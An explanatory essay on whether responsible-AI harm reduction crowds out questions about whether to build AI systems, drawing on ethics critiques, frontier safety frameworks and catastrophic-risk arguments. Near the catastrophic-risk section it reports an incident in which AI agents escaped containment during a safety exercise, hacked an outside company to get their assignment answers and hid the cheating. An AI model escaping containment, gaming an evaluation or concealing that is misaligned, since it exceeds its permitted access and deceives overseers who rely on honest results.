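# Can Reducing AI's Harms Substitute for Questioning the Course of Its Development?

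## What responsible-AI programmes do and what they take as given

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, defines responsible AI as the practices and governance arrangements that aim to make AI systems safe, fair and beneficial, and to make them perform as intended. An organisation that adopts responsible AI normally sets up a responsible-AI programme, a set of principles, reviews, tests and safeguards by which it tries to keep its own AI systems from causing harm. Such programmes have become common in business. According to the report, the share of firms with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24% to 11% in 2025.

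Most responsible-AI work is harm reduction. It aims to lower the damage that AI systems do, on the assumption that the systems will be built anyway. Examples include a fairness test on a lending model and a filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to culture a pathogen. Critics object that all of this work can succeed without anyone asking whether a system should exist. Defenders answer that AI systems harm people now, whatever one thinks of the industry's course, and that safety work sometimes changes that course too. The programmes fall into two rather different families.

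### Ethics programmes and frontier safety frameworks

Ethics programmes came first. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who do this work in companies. Its search begins at 2018 because most technology companies took up responsible AI in that year. Public worry over privacy breaches, biased systems and the use of AI in decisions about bail, loans and jobs had led companies, universities, governments and charities to publish guidelines, more than 80 according to *Challenges of responsible AI in practice* (Sadek, Kallina and colleagues, 2024). The guidelines contain much the same abstract principles, such as privacy, fairness and accountability. One of Microsoft's principles, "AI systems should treat all people fairly", does not specify which of several conflicting measures of fairness an engineer should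 use.

Companies therefore adopt procedures to put their principles into practice. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, a case study of OpenAI, lists the common ones: audits for bias, model cards and datasheets (standard documents describing a model or dataset and its limits), incident logs, risk tiers and review boards.

 

Few companies run such a system on Microsoft's scale. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* describes a process based on the Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook dating from 2019. A product team maps the risks of its system, measures them with tests, and manages them with filters, access controls and documentation. Central reviewers then check the results before release. Some proposals also go to a Sensitive Uses review, because their foreseeable use or misuse could affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or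 psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Between July 2025 and June 2026 the company supported more than 450 of these reviews, along with nearly 2,500 reviews of generative-AI products and features. It also commissioned human-rights impact assessments of its AI work in 2018 and 2024. Deng and colleagues found that responsible-AI work across the industry had become more professional and routine, but that the people doing it often still lacked training, organisational support and tools that fitted their product.

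The other family is newer and concerns a handful of companies. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, and its frontier safety framework is the policy it publishes on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first pilot followed that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such a policy, and four more joined later. By the time METR released *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve had published one.

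In a typical framework, the developer describes a route to catastrophe, such as a model that helps novices make a biological weapon or one that automates AI research. It then defines a capability threshold, the point at which a model would make that route much easier, and tests its models against it. A model that comes close to the threshold needs tighter security, so that nobody can steal its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), and safeguards against misuse once customers have access. OpenAI's version has two levels. "High" requires safeguards before deployment, and "Critical" requires them while the model is still under development, whether or not the company plans to release it. A promise of this form is usually called an if-then commitment.

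Frameworks began as voluntary documents, but California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow one. A California State Assembly analysis called the bill's approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than that of SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI legislation up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the American state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice. Laws that copy industry practice also adopt its starting assumptions.

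The two families grew out of separate research communities. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 3,555 papers from AI ethics and AI safety. The ethics papers dealt mostly with injustice and tangible harms from systems already in use, while the safety papers focused mostly on risks that growing capabilities might bring. About 95% of the papers did not engage in depth with the other field's concerns. The separation can be less sharp inside companies. Microsoft, for example, now connects its frontier framework to the same Standard that governs its ethics reviews.

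### Direction, pace and scope

The course of AI development, or development trajectory, has three parts. Direction is what kinds of system developers build, such as general-purpose agents or narrow tools for reading medical scans. Pace is how fast they build them. Scope is what people use AI for, including whether to use it for a given purpose at all. A programme can take one of these as given and still challenge another.

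Ethics programmes come closest to the larger question when they address scope. The EU's AI Act, for example, writes a judgement about scope into law by classing some systems as an "unacceptable" risk. Yet Chappidi and Singh (2026) argue in *To Build or Not to Build?* that responsible-AI research has mostly studied systems after deployment and has paid little attention to the decision to start building. They examine decisions not to begin a system, which they call "non-development", and decisions to stop later but before release, which they call "abandonment". Drawing on a wide range of academic and other sources, they identify six kinds of reason for these decisions: ethical concerns, feedback from the people affected, technical trouble during development, organisational politics, lack of resources, and law. Only the first is ethical in the ordinary sense, and a company may drop a dubious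 product for another reason, such as the cost of labelling the data.

Responsible-AI programmes pay less attention to the direction of AI development. In *Deciding How to Respond*, Fourie (2025) argues that responsible-AI governance starts from AI systems and their risks, and seldom from what people need. His example is the European Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act. Only one of the six policy problems it set out concerned the danger of missing out on AI's benefits, and the Commission framed that one in terms of European competitiveness. A regulator who works this way can rank proposed systems by how dangerous they are, but nothing in the method prompts the regulator to consider useful systems that nobody has proposed.

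Frontier frameworks address the pace of development more fully than ethics programmes do, since an ethics review affects speed only by delaying a particular release. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks. Such a halt would be a pause, a temporary stop to training or release. Pacing is a milder measure in which developers deliberately slow the growth of capabilities so that safeguards can keep up. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, reported in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. The frameworks treat rapid development as normal and a stop as an exception that particular test results must justify.

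### An invented example: scoring job applicants from video

Suppose a software company plans a hiring tool for employers. Applicants record answers to set questions, and the tool uses their words, voice and facial movements to score their likely job performance. Recruiters see only the applicants who score above a cut-off. The company trains the tool on old interview recordings, paired with the ratings that supervisors later gave to the people hired.

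A harm-reduction review would begin with error rates. Imagine that among applicants who could do the job well, the tool passes 60% of native speakers and 40% of people with a foreign accent. The engineers add recordings and remove some voice features, and the pass rates change to 58% and 56%. This is a real gain for the people who now get an interview. The reviewers would then consider consent, human review and appeal. Stanford HAI illustrates good oversight with a similar case, in which an employer using an AI screening tool should have a person review every adverse decision, tell candidates about the AI, explain the key factors, and offer a clear way to ask for reconsideration.

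Equal error rates across groups don't show that a tool's score means anything. A tool that rejected applicants at random, at the same rate in every group, would also have equal error rates. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* has a useful vocabulary for discussing whether a score is meaningful.

The 2026 paper separates ethical considerations, such as harms and rights, from epistemic ones, namely what one can legitimately infer from data and whether the proxies are adequate. The tool uses a supervisor's rating as a proxy for good work, and a facial movement as a proxy for a future rating. If these proxies do not support a sound inference from facial movement to good work, balancing the training data cannot fix the tool. A thorough harm-reduction review would also test for this, and might stop the project as a result.

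Even if the score does predict performance, questions remain about scope, direction and pace. The question about scope is whether employers should judge people by face and voice at all, since some applicants have a stammer or facial paralysis and everyone else will learn to perform for the camera. The question about direction is what else could be built with the money, perhaps a test in which applicants do a sample of the work. Pace matters because supervisors' ratings of the new recruits take a year to come in. If 300 employers adopt the tool in its first six months, any mistake will have affected most of its victims before anyone can detect it.

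| Question | Answer that calls for changes | Answer that could mean "do not build" |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates: does the tool reject able applicants more often in some groups? | The gap closes with better data | The gap survives every repair the team can make |
| Consent: can applicants refuse? | Employers agree to offer a live interview instead | Refusal costs the applicant the job |
| Human review: does a person check rejections? | Recruiters need more time for each case | There are too many rejections to check, which is why employers want the tool |
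| Appeal: can applicants contest a score? | The developer can add usable reasons | Nobody can explain a score well enough to contest it |
| Scope: should employers score applicants this way? | Only a transcript of the answers is fair material | Judging people by face and voice is wrong even when it is accurate |
| Direction: what else could the money build? | Part of the budget should go to an alternative | A work-sample test would choose better at the same cost |
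| Pace: is there time to learn from early use? | One employer can try it for a year first | Customers will not wait for the results |

Every row has an answer that could end the project, so harm reduction and non-development are not opposites. The rows differ in what usually follows an unfavourable answer. After a poor result on error rates, the team collects more data. If the team accepts an objection to judging people by their faces, it has nothing to repair. An unfavourable answer on pace may only delay the project, while one on direction can end it even if the tool would have harmed no one.

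Some ethics guidance does ask developers to consider whether to use AI at all. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tells them to ask at the outset whether they have to use AI for the task, to list the benefits and harms, and to consider whether to proceed. It offers no general rule for when the harms are too great, and leaves that to the team. But in a case study of a model that predicts prison terms, it concludes that the best practice is not to pursue the task. There is often no standard for deciding whether to proceed, and no one with the authority to act on the decision.

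### Three claims that often run together

Critics of responsible AI make at least three claims, and evidence for one of them often does duty for another.

The claim that harm reduction is worthless looks false as a general verdict, though it may well be true of particular programmes. It has some support where a programme consists of principles alone. Sadek and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which software engineers and computer-science students worked through eleven ethical decisions, and reading a professional code of ethics made practically no difference to their choices. But that result is about the effect of reading a document, so it doesn't apply to an audit that finds a 20-point gap between groups and leads engineers to close it.

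A more modest claim is that harm reduction is insufficient, because a programme can do everything it promises and still leave open whether the system should exist. A single example is enough to show this, provided the system passes every reasonable test and society still has good reason not to build it. The video tool is such a system for anyone who thinks employers should not score faces. People can make this claim without opposing responsible AI. Fourie says he values the risk-based approach and wants to add to it, and Chappidi and Singh want to make non-development a recognised part of responsible practice.

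The boldest claim is that harm-reduction programmes crowd out the question of whether to build a system, so that fewer people ask it or they ask it with less effect. Attention and money are limited, and a company facing demands for a ban on video scoring can point to its audit. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) reports a related warning from several scholars about "governance-lite", in which a vague signal such as an ethics statement replaces real accountability. The crowding-out claim is causal, so testing it requires comparing how hard people press the question when a programme exists with how hard they would have pressed it otherwise. Without the programme they might have pressed it less, because published error rates can also give a product's opponents their best evidence.

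Harm reduction can crowd out questions about the course of AI development even when it is worthwhile. If anything, effective work is more likely to do so, since an audit that makes a tool fairer also makes it easier to accept. The worry about crowding-out is therefore not answered by showing that audits work, or proved by showing that they leave open what course development should take. If they do leave that open, this alone is enough to show that harm reduction cannot substitute for a decision about the course. Crowding-out affects whether the two can coexist.

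### The positions and where they part

Some critics start from the harms AI does today. They argue that companies prefer questions they can answer without giving up a product, and that reforming a bad system can entrench it. Others start from catastrophic risk. They doubt that any known safeguard would hold for systems much more capable than people, so they want limits on development itself. Both groups reject the present course, but they may distrust each other's reasons. In the few papers that confront the other field directly, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found ethics researchers arguing that talk of losing control credits AI with abilities it often lacks, or that it hides the damage already under way.

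Defenders of harm reduction disagree with both. They argue that people need protection from existing systems, whoever turns out to be right about the future. They also make the more ambitious claim that if-then commitments and similar measures can slow or redirect development from within.

Much of this dispute depends on facts. If ethics reviews regularly stop products, and frontier developers hold back when their safeguards fall short, then harm reduction already affects the scope and pace of development. If safer systems mainly win customers and investment, harm reduction may speed development up. The critics also assume that someone could change the course, which many in the industry doubt. The remaining disagreement is about authority. The developer of the video tool can decide not to build it, an employer can decline to buy it, and a legislature can ban it, but the applicants, who bear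 most of the risk, have no say unless one of the others gives them one.

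## The argument that reducing harms diverts attention from whether to build

Scholars of ethics, law and the social study of technology have done most to develop the crowding-out claim. Few of them object to reducing harm as such. They worry about what happens to other questions once companies, governments and researchers treat harm reduction as the main business of AI ethics. At its strongest, their argument runs like this:

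1. Some AI systems have an objectionable purpose, or cannot do what their makers promise, and no repair would make them acceptable.
2. Responsible-AI programmes look mainly for faults that a developer can repair while keeping the system.
3. Repairing these faults makes a system easier to defend, and sometimes makes it better at the objectionable purpose.
4. Researchers, regulators and the public have limited time and money for scrutinising AI, so effort spent on repairs leaves less for deciding whether to build.
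5. Therefore, responsible-AI programmes help some systems to survive that people would otherwise have stopped.

Someone could accept the first three premises and still reject the conclusion, since work on reducing harms may attract people and money that would not otherwise have gone into any work on AI. The critics have good evidence for the first three premises but much less for the claim that reducing harms takes effort away from the question of whether to build.

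### Better face recognition and better surveillance

By 2018 many academics and companies were working to correct bias in algorithms. In *The Seductive Diversion of ‘Solving’ Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, Powles and Nissenbaum (2018) raised three objections to this work. First, treating bias as a computing problem hides its social causes. Second, a successful correction can itself do damage. Third, the focus on bias draws attention away from larger questions, including "Should we be building these systems at all?"

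Powles and Nissenbaum give the example of a face-recognition system that works poorly on women of colour because few of them appear in its training data or among its designers. Engineers can add photographs until the error rates are equal, but Powles and Nissenbaum argue that this success does damage because it helps to perfect a surveillance tool, which can now identify people it used to miss.

How persuasive the example is depends on which harm one considers. Police in Michigan held Robert Williams, a Black man, for 30 hours after software wrongly matched him to blurry footage of a watch thief, according to Prospect's *Want to stop harmful tech?* (2023). More accurate software might have spared him, but it would make things worse for a protester whose only protection from being identified in a crowd was the software's errors. An audit of error rates counts false matches like Williams's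 but not the harm done by correct ones.

The essay also explains why a company might welcome talk of bias. Admitting to bias concedes little, because it still implies that the system is coming and needs improvement. Since no engineer can fully remove a bias that has social causes, the work never ends, and the company can present each relative gain in fairness as a victory. This account of incentives is plausible, but showing that anyone reasons this way would take evidence from inside companies.

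Powles and Nissenbaum still supported oversight. According to cApStAn's *Is solving bias in artificial intelligence distracting us from the real issues*, a short digest of their essay, they called for accountability mechanisms outside companies and open to citizens, and for a standing power to stop automated systems that cause serious social harm. A year later, Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) divided reformers into "bias-fixers", who included most of the big technology companies, and "bias-blockers", who thought AI had no place in some high-stakes decisions.

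### How ethics statements frame the choice

The bias-fixers' outlook is easy to find in the documents that launched AI ethics. In *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer*, Greene, Hoffmann and Stark (2019) studied seven prominent public statements from between December 2015 and May 2018. These included the Montreal and Toronto Declarations and statements from OpenAI, the industry-backed Partnership on AI, and the ethics board of Axon, the police-equipment company formerly known as Taser. They used frame analysis, a method from communications research that examines what a text makes prominent and what it leaves out. One author labelled passages and built a list of themes, and the other two reviewed the results.

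All seven statements presented AI as a force of historic change that people can only adapt to, while also making experts responsible for the values it embodies. On this view, the systems are coming anyway, so ethics is a matter of designing them well. The statements called for ethical scrutiny of design decisions but not the same scrutiny of business decisions. Greene and his co-authors call this outlook "better building" and conclude that no statement offered "not building" as an alternative. The Toronto Declaration, drafted by human-rights groups, came closest. It told companies they "should consider not deploying" a system if the risk of rights violations was too high or impossible to reduce. Axon's chief executive, by contrast, called it "both naive and counterproductive" to say that police shouldn't have the new technologies, and his ethics board had no veto.

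The conclusion is a little too strong. The Partnership on AI's tenets, which the paper quotes, oppose developing AI that would violate international conventions or human rights. This is a limit on what to build, though a vague one. Seven prominent statements also cannot show how most organisations thought, and a review board may go further in private than its employer does in public. Still, human-rights lawyers, AI researchers and a stun-gun maker all wrote about AI in strikingly similar terms.

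Greene and colleagues worry more that companies will adopt their critics' language and change its meaning than that companies will ignore the critics. Microsoft, for example, described its work on recognising darker faces as inclusion. The technologist and organiser Nabil Hassein had already asked who would benefit from machines that reliably identify Black people.

Legal language can change in a similar way. In *Responsible AI*, Raso (2024) studied the responsible-AI movement by attending its workshops, interviewing its leading figures and reading its documents, especially the Montreal Declaration. She describes it as a "self-legitimizing project" that resembles corporate social responsibility. Its members talk about transparency where the public-law terms would be notice or access to information, and about explainable decisions where public law would require reasons that justify the decision.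 Someone who has lost a benefit could therefore receive an accurate explanation of how the software reached a bad result without receiving a reason that supports it. Raso also found that responsible-AI initiatives aim to make the public trust AI systems, partly so that more people will adopt them. This supports the premise that repairs make systems easier to defend, since some of these initiatives openly seek acceptance.

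### Prison reform and Gorz's distinction

Chen (2023), policy director of the research institute Data & Society, wrote *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* just after the British and American governments had announced new bodies for AI safety. He draws a parallel with the history of American prisons, relying on *The First Civil Right* by the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. In her account, the Truman administration wanted to protect Black Americans from white mobs, and it defined the right to safety as freedom from "lawless violence". This definition made state violence legitimate as long as officials followed procedure. Reformers who had hoped to end the violence ended up modernising the police, and the improved institutions went on to imprison far more people.

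Chen fears that "safe AI" will do the same to objections to AI. Once safety means passing an audit, a campaigner who objects to the mass collection of data, or to the decline of workers' power, can complain only that the audit was poor. Chen grants that AI should be safe and that the people making it safer do useful work.

The parallel shows how a reform could narrow a debate, but it is weaker evidence that this has happened with AI. Prisons grew for many reasons besides procedural reform, and in 2023 there was little AI law for anyone to point to. CSIS found that the laws American states have since passed mostly mirror existing industry practice. This fits Chen's prediction, but effective industry lobbying alone could also explain it.

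Reformers cannot tell from Chen's warning which reforms to avoid. The Austrian-French theorist André Gorz offered a test in the 1960s, when the left was arguing over whether to seek small improvements or hold out for revolution. He proposed "non-reformist reforms", which Jacobin's *André Gorz’s Non-Reformist Reforms Show How We Can Transform the World Today* (2021) describes as changes that bring immediate gains and build a movement's strength for a wider struggle. Gorz wanted such reforms to "make power tangible now", a phrase that Working Library's *Strategy for Labor* quotes from his book of the same name. An ordinary reform may reduce suffering just as much, but it leaves power where it was and can make the system more secure.

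Pre-trial detention offers an AI example of both kinds of reform. Many American courts use software that estimates how risky it would be to release a defendant before trial. Retraining the software until its errors fall equally on Black and white defendants would be a reform that entrenches the system. Some people who would otherwise have stayed in jail would go home, but judges would also have a more respectable reason for detaining the rest. Chelsea Barabas, then a doctoral student at MIT, was working with a team that hoped to improve such algorithms. Prospect reports that community organisers persuaded her that the work risked perpetuating a larger injustice, and the team instead built a tool that measured the risk that a judge would unlawfully deprive someone of liberty.

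A tool like this weakens the system if defence lawyers and organisers can use it to challenge judges, but changes nothing if it stays in a research paper. Similarly, an employer that commissions an audit of its hiring software and keeps the results to itself strengthens its own position. Workers gain some power if their union can demand the audit, read it and have the software suspended. Whether a responsible-AI programme passes Gorz's test therefore depends on who can start a review, who sees the findings and who can act on them.

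### Systems that cannot work

Sometimes the case for refusing a system needs no theory of power, because the system does not work. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that critics of AI assume, as its sellers do, that the products work. Auditors of hiring tools, for instance, tend to apply the four-fifths rule, which compares the rates at which a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 42% of women, it passes, because 42 is more than four-fifths of 50. The auditors rarely mention whether anyone has checked that the tool picks good workers.

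To show how often this assumption fails, the four authors began with a database of more than 800 AI controversies, compiled with help from journalists. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology itself had caused the reported harm, and sorted the failures into four groups: impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures that appear after deployment, and false or misleading claims about what a product can do. Many of the failures could, in principle, have been repaired. For example, the designers of Idaho's formula for setting disability assistance had thrown out two-thirds of their records because of errors, and a better dataset might have produced a better formula.

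Some tasks are impossible in concept because nothing observable bears on what the system is supposed to predict. The paper's leading example is software that claims to detect criminality from a face. Other tasks are impossible in practice because nobody has the data. Predictive policing would need accurate records of where crimes occur, but police records also reflect which victims report crimes and where officers patrol.

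Suppose engineers train a criminality detector on photographs of people with and without arrest records. With more data, it may get better at predicting arrests. If they equalise its error rates, it predicts arrests about as well for every group. Neither improvement brings it closer to detecting criminality, because arrest records don't measure it. The engineers could relabel the product accurately, as an arrest predictor, which few people would want, or they could drop it. Raji and her co-authors add that dysfunction simplifies the decision, because nobody has to weigh benefits against harms if the product provides no benefit.

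The 283 cases cannot show how often AI fails, since all of them come from a collection of controversies. The authors also accept that claims of impossibility sometimes rest on disputed philosophical assumptions, which makes them hard to use in practice. In June 2022, before ChatGPT existed, they called the fear of losing control of AI "extremely premature". That judgement has dated badly, as general-purpose systems have since become far more capable. But greater capability does not make an impossible task possible. A photograph still contains nothing from which a stronger model could infer criminality. An official report on advanced systems, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), reproduces the critique's taxonomy and warns about general-purpose AI on tasks beyond its capability.

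Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, describes how this argument shaped EU law on software that claims to recognise emotions. The first draft of the AI Act would have allowed the software as long as people were told about it and their data had some extra protection. Critics replied that these safeguards risked legitimising a practice with almost no scientific basis. The final Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education, though it exempts law enforcement in some cases. The ban would probably cover a video hiring tool that scored applicants' emotions, but not one that scored only their words.

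### Other directions for AI

Deciding not to build something frees resources for building something else, and several critics have proposed alternatives. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) object to the direction of the whole industry. The group includes economists, computer scientists and a political theorist. They criticise what they call "actually existing AI", the programme of the leading companies, which they define by its commitments to surpassing human abilities, making machines work without human input, and centralising money and decisions.

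In their view, the first two commitments lead to the third. If developers measure success by what a machine can do alone, the clearest success is a system with as many resources and as few people behind it as possible. They cite GPT-3, which OpenAI developed with about 150 employees and a billion dollars from Microsoft, and say few groups that small are likely ever to have directed so much capital.

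The economic part of their case depends on the balance between displacement, in which machines take over tasks that people used to do, and reinstatement, in which technology creates new tasks that people do better than machines. Between 1947 and 1987 the two roughly balanced in the United States, and workers' share of national income held steady. After that, displacement outpaced reinstatement and the share fell. If the balance depends on what engineers choose to build, funders can shift it, and the group wants them to spend more on tools that help people work together. Its examples of such tools include Wikipedia, Taiwan's online democracy projects and the personal computer.

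Their argument identifies a harm that reviews of individual products would miss. A thousand automation tools could each be fair, accurate and secure, and together still move income from workers to owners. But the figures end in 2017, so they concern automation in general and are weak evidence about recent AI. The group also called the dominant programme unproductive, and the abilities of general-purpose systems since 2021 are strong evidence against that. Their worry about concentrated power does not depend on the programme failing and, if anything, grows as it succeeds.

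More recently, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has taken up the same theme. Before the India AI Impact Summit of 2026, it and two partner organisations published *Reframing Impact*, a series of interviews about alternatives. In her interview, Abeba Birhane, who runs the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, attacks "AI for good" projects. She argues that hunger and violence against women call for political will and negotiation, which software does not supply. She would rather fund small organisations that build technology for their own communities, although she names none.

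Her other proposal, that governments should demand sound evidence of a system's benefits as well as documentation of its risks, is easier to apply. Under an ordinary risk review, a product with few known harms can pass even if nobody has shown that it helps. If a buyer asks first for proof of benefit, that product fails unless the developer can show that it helps. The review would then cover whether to build the system, instead of leaving that decision to a separate political campaign.

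### How often researchers discuss limits

The charge that responsible AI neglects the course of development is partly a claim about what people write, and the 2026 survey by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh allows a rough check. Its most detailed figures cover the 163 papers, out of 3,555, in which ethics or safety researchers engage in depth with the other field. The figures group these papers by how the authors treat the other field, not by whether the papers are about ethics or safety. In 72 papers, the concerns of both fields appear side by side with little discussion of the tensions between them, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call "compartmentalized coexistence". In 32, the authors reject the other field's approach ("radical confrontation"), and in 59 they work through the differences in search of common problems ("critical bridging").

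A language model read each paper and recorded the risks and remedies central to it. Each percentage is the share of papers in that column that discuss a topic, whether or not they favour it. The final column gives the total number of papers implied by the percentages.

| Topic | Coexistence (72 papers) | Confrontation (32 papers) | Bridging (59 papers) | All 163 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety interventions | 67% | 47% | 59% | 98 (60%) |
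| Safety evaluation and benchmarking | 67% | 34% | 49% | 88 (54%) |
| Governance processes inside organisations | 21% | 25% | 27% | 39 (24%) |
| Critical examination of AI concepts and narratives | 4% | 28% | 24% | 26 (16%) |
| Controls on high-risk AI development and deployment | 1% | 9% | 2% | 5 (3%) |

About five of the 163 papers discuss controls on high-risk development and deployment, and the 9% in the confrontation column represents only three papers. Researchers question the stories told about AI roughly five times as often as they discuss restricting it.

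The wider collection gives a similar impression. One of the two authors read the titles and abstracts and assigned each paper up to three topics from a list of 149 remedies, none of which is declining to build a system. "Understanding sources of bias" was assigned 453 times, and "capability thresholds, red lines, and hard constraints" 39 times.

These counts fit the critics' description of the field, with some reservations. The lack of a category for refusal partly reflects the choice of headings, since a paper that argues for refusal would have to go under another one. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* is itself in the collection. Nobody checked the language model's topic labels against an independent human reading. More importantly, research papers are only indirect evidence about company programmes, and no count can show what these researchers would have written about if they had not been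 working on harm reduction.

### Objections

Defenders of responsible AI can fairly say that stopping is already an option. Most of the frontier frameworks that METR examined provide for a halt, Smith and colleagues' playbook rules out predicting prison terms, and several companies have withdrawn face-recognition products. So programmes tend to look for repairable faults, but they don't always. Critics answer that the option to stop means little if nobody uses it. Sharma writes that decisions against deployment are rare, and a board like Axon's has no power to impose them. The grounds for stopping also matter, because a programme that halts systems only when they fail a test will let through any system that passes, however bad its purpose.

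A harder objection is that existing systems are already hurting people. Michigan's MIDAS software falsely accused more than 20,000 people of unemployment fraud. Raji and colleagues recount that one of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and that the state took two years to clear him. A working appeals process would have helped him sooner than a campaign against automated welfare. Critics who oppose such repairs because they entrench the system are asking people like Russell to go without help while they pursue a victory that may never come.

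The disagreement depends partly on how much longer a repair would keep a harmful system in use. Suppose a system wrongly accuses 1,000 people a year, and public anger would close it in two years, after 2,000 false accusations. A repair would cut the rate to 400 a year but would also calm the anger. If the repaired system closes in less than five years, the repair has reduced the total harm. If it runs for ten, there will be 4,000 false accusations, twice as many as without the repair. When the system is unlikely to be closed even without the repair, the repair is clearly worth making. The critics' case is strongest when a repair would prevent an imminent ban, and for systems that also do harm when they work correctly.

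If conscientious people refuse to do the work, they may also leave it to others with fewer scruples. Prospect recounts how American architects faced this objection over prisons, where someone less humane might design the solitary-confinement cells that humane designers turned down. In 2020, after a campaign that began in 2003, the American Institute of Architects forbade members to design execution chambers or cells for long-term isolation. A rule for a whole profession partly answers the objection, because a client can't just turn to another member. AI engineers have no professional body with comparable authority, so one engineer's refusal is much easier to get round.

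The argument's most serious weakness is that its proponents assert diversion more often than they measure it. Powles and Nissenbaum describe incentives, Greene and his co-authors interpret texts, and Chen reasons from history. None of this shows that people would have pressed harder for a ban if nobody had been trying to fix the system. Research on bias in face recognition may well have helped the technology's opponents. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union tested Amazon's software on members of Congress, and it falsely matched 28 of them, disproportionately people of colour, with police mugshots. According to Prospect, more than 20 American cities and states have since banned or restricted police use of the technology, though some later reversed their decisions.

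Emotion recognition allows a rough comparison between the EU and the United States. In the EU, a partial ban followed a harm-reduction measure, so the milder proposal did not prevent the stronger one. It may even have given opponents a text to attack. In the United States, Sharma found only a few state and local laws on software that predicts job fit, and they required little more than notice and bias audits. This looks more like what the critics would predict, but the United States regulates most technology lightly, and that alone could explain the difference.

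## The argument that catastrophic risk requires limits on development itself

A second group of critics also denies that reducing harms can replace decisions about the course of AI, but their reason is the risk of catastrophe. Many of them would welcome powerful AI tools for medicine or science. They fear that developers will build systems so capable that a single failure could kill most people or leave them permanently powerless, and that no current safeguard would reliably prevent such a failure.

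The argument begins with a gap between what AI systems can do and how well anyone understands them. Engineers train a model instead of writing out its rules, so they cannot predict its behavior from its design. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute, warned that not even the creators of the newest systems could "understand, predict, or reliably control" them. Events in 2026 strengthened this premise. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment. They also tried to hide their cheating. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to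 Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026).

The next premise is that some failures can't be corrected. Engineers normally learn from accidents, and Michigan eventually cleared people whom its software had falsely accused of fraud. But if a system permanently escaped human control, nobody could correct the mistake. The OpenAI incident doesn't support this premise. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that nobody was hurt and the damage was minimal.

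If both premises hold, developers could add sensible safeguards to every new model and still run a large total risk. The critics conclude that someone must limit how fast capabilities grow, or rule out the most dangerous goal.

### How a small risk accumulates

Suppose each new generation of frontier models has a 2% chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe. The chance of getting through ten generations without one is 0.98^10, or about 82%, which leaves about an 18% chance of catastrophe. Over fifty generations, that chance rises to about 64%. A review board that considers one model at a time weighs only a 2% risk each time, so it might approve ten models in a row without ever deciding whether an 18% risk is acceptable.

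This calculation assumes that the generations are independent, so that surviving the first nine is no evidence about the tenth. It also assumes that the risk stays at 2%. Other assumptions give very different totals:

| Assumption (first generation's risk is always 2%) | Chance of catastrophe within ten generations |
|---|---|
| Each generation has its own independent 2% risk | 18% |
| One shared flaw decides the outcome for all ten | 2% |
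| Risks are independent and halve each time | Just under 4% |
| Risks are independent and grow by a quarter each time | 50% |

The second row describes a world in which every developer relies on the same training method, and the method is either sound for all ten generations or fatal in the first. Surviving the first generation would then show that the other nine were safe. The third row matters more for the dispute over harm reduction. If safeguards improved fast enough to halve the risk with each generation, the total risk would stay below 4% however many generations followed. The accumulation of risk is therefore not enough to show that development needs limits. The critics also need their first premise, that control is falling behind. If that is true, the world is closer to the fourth row.

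Slowing development does not by itself reduce the total risk. Ten generations of AI with a 2% risk each carry a combined risk of about 18%, whether they take five years or fifty. Delay helps if researchers use the time to make each generation safer. Cutting the risk per generation to 1%, for example, would bring the total down to just under 10%. Ruling out a goal lowers the total by reducing the number of dangerous generations.

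### Four demands

The 2023 letter mainly concerned the pace of AI development. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" any training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's newest model at the time. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. They did not want "a pause on AI development in general". They also addressed the direction of development by asking researchers to concentrate on making existing systems more accurate, transparent and trustworthy.

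Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought this far too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), he called for a worldwide shutdown of large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, set out the full case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with anything like current methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in Lawfare's review). *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, calls for an international ban on frontier AI, enforced by military action if necessary.

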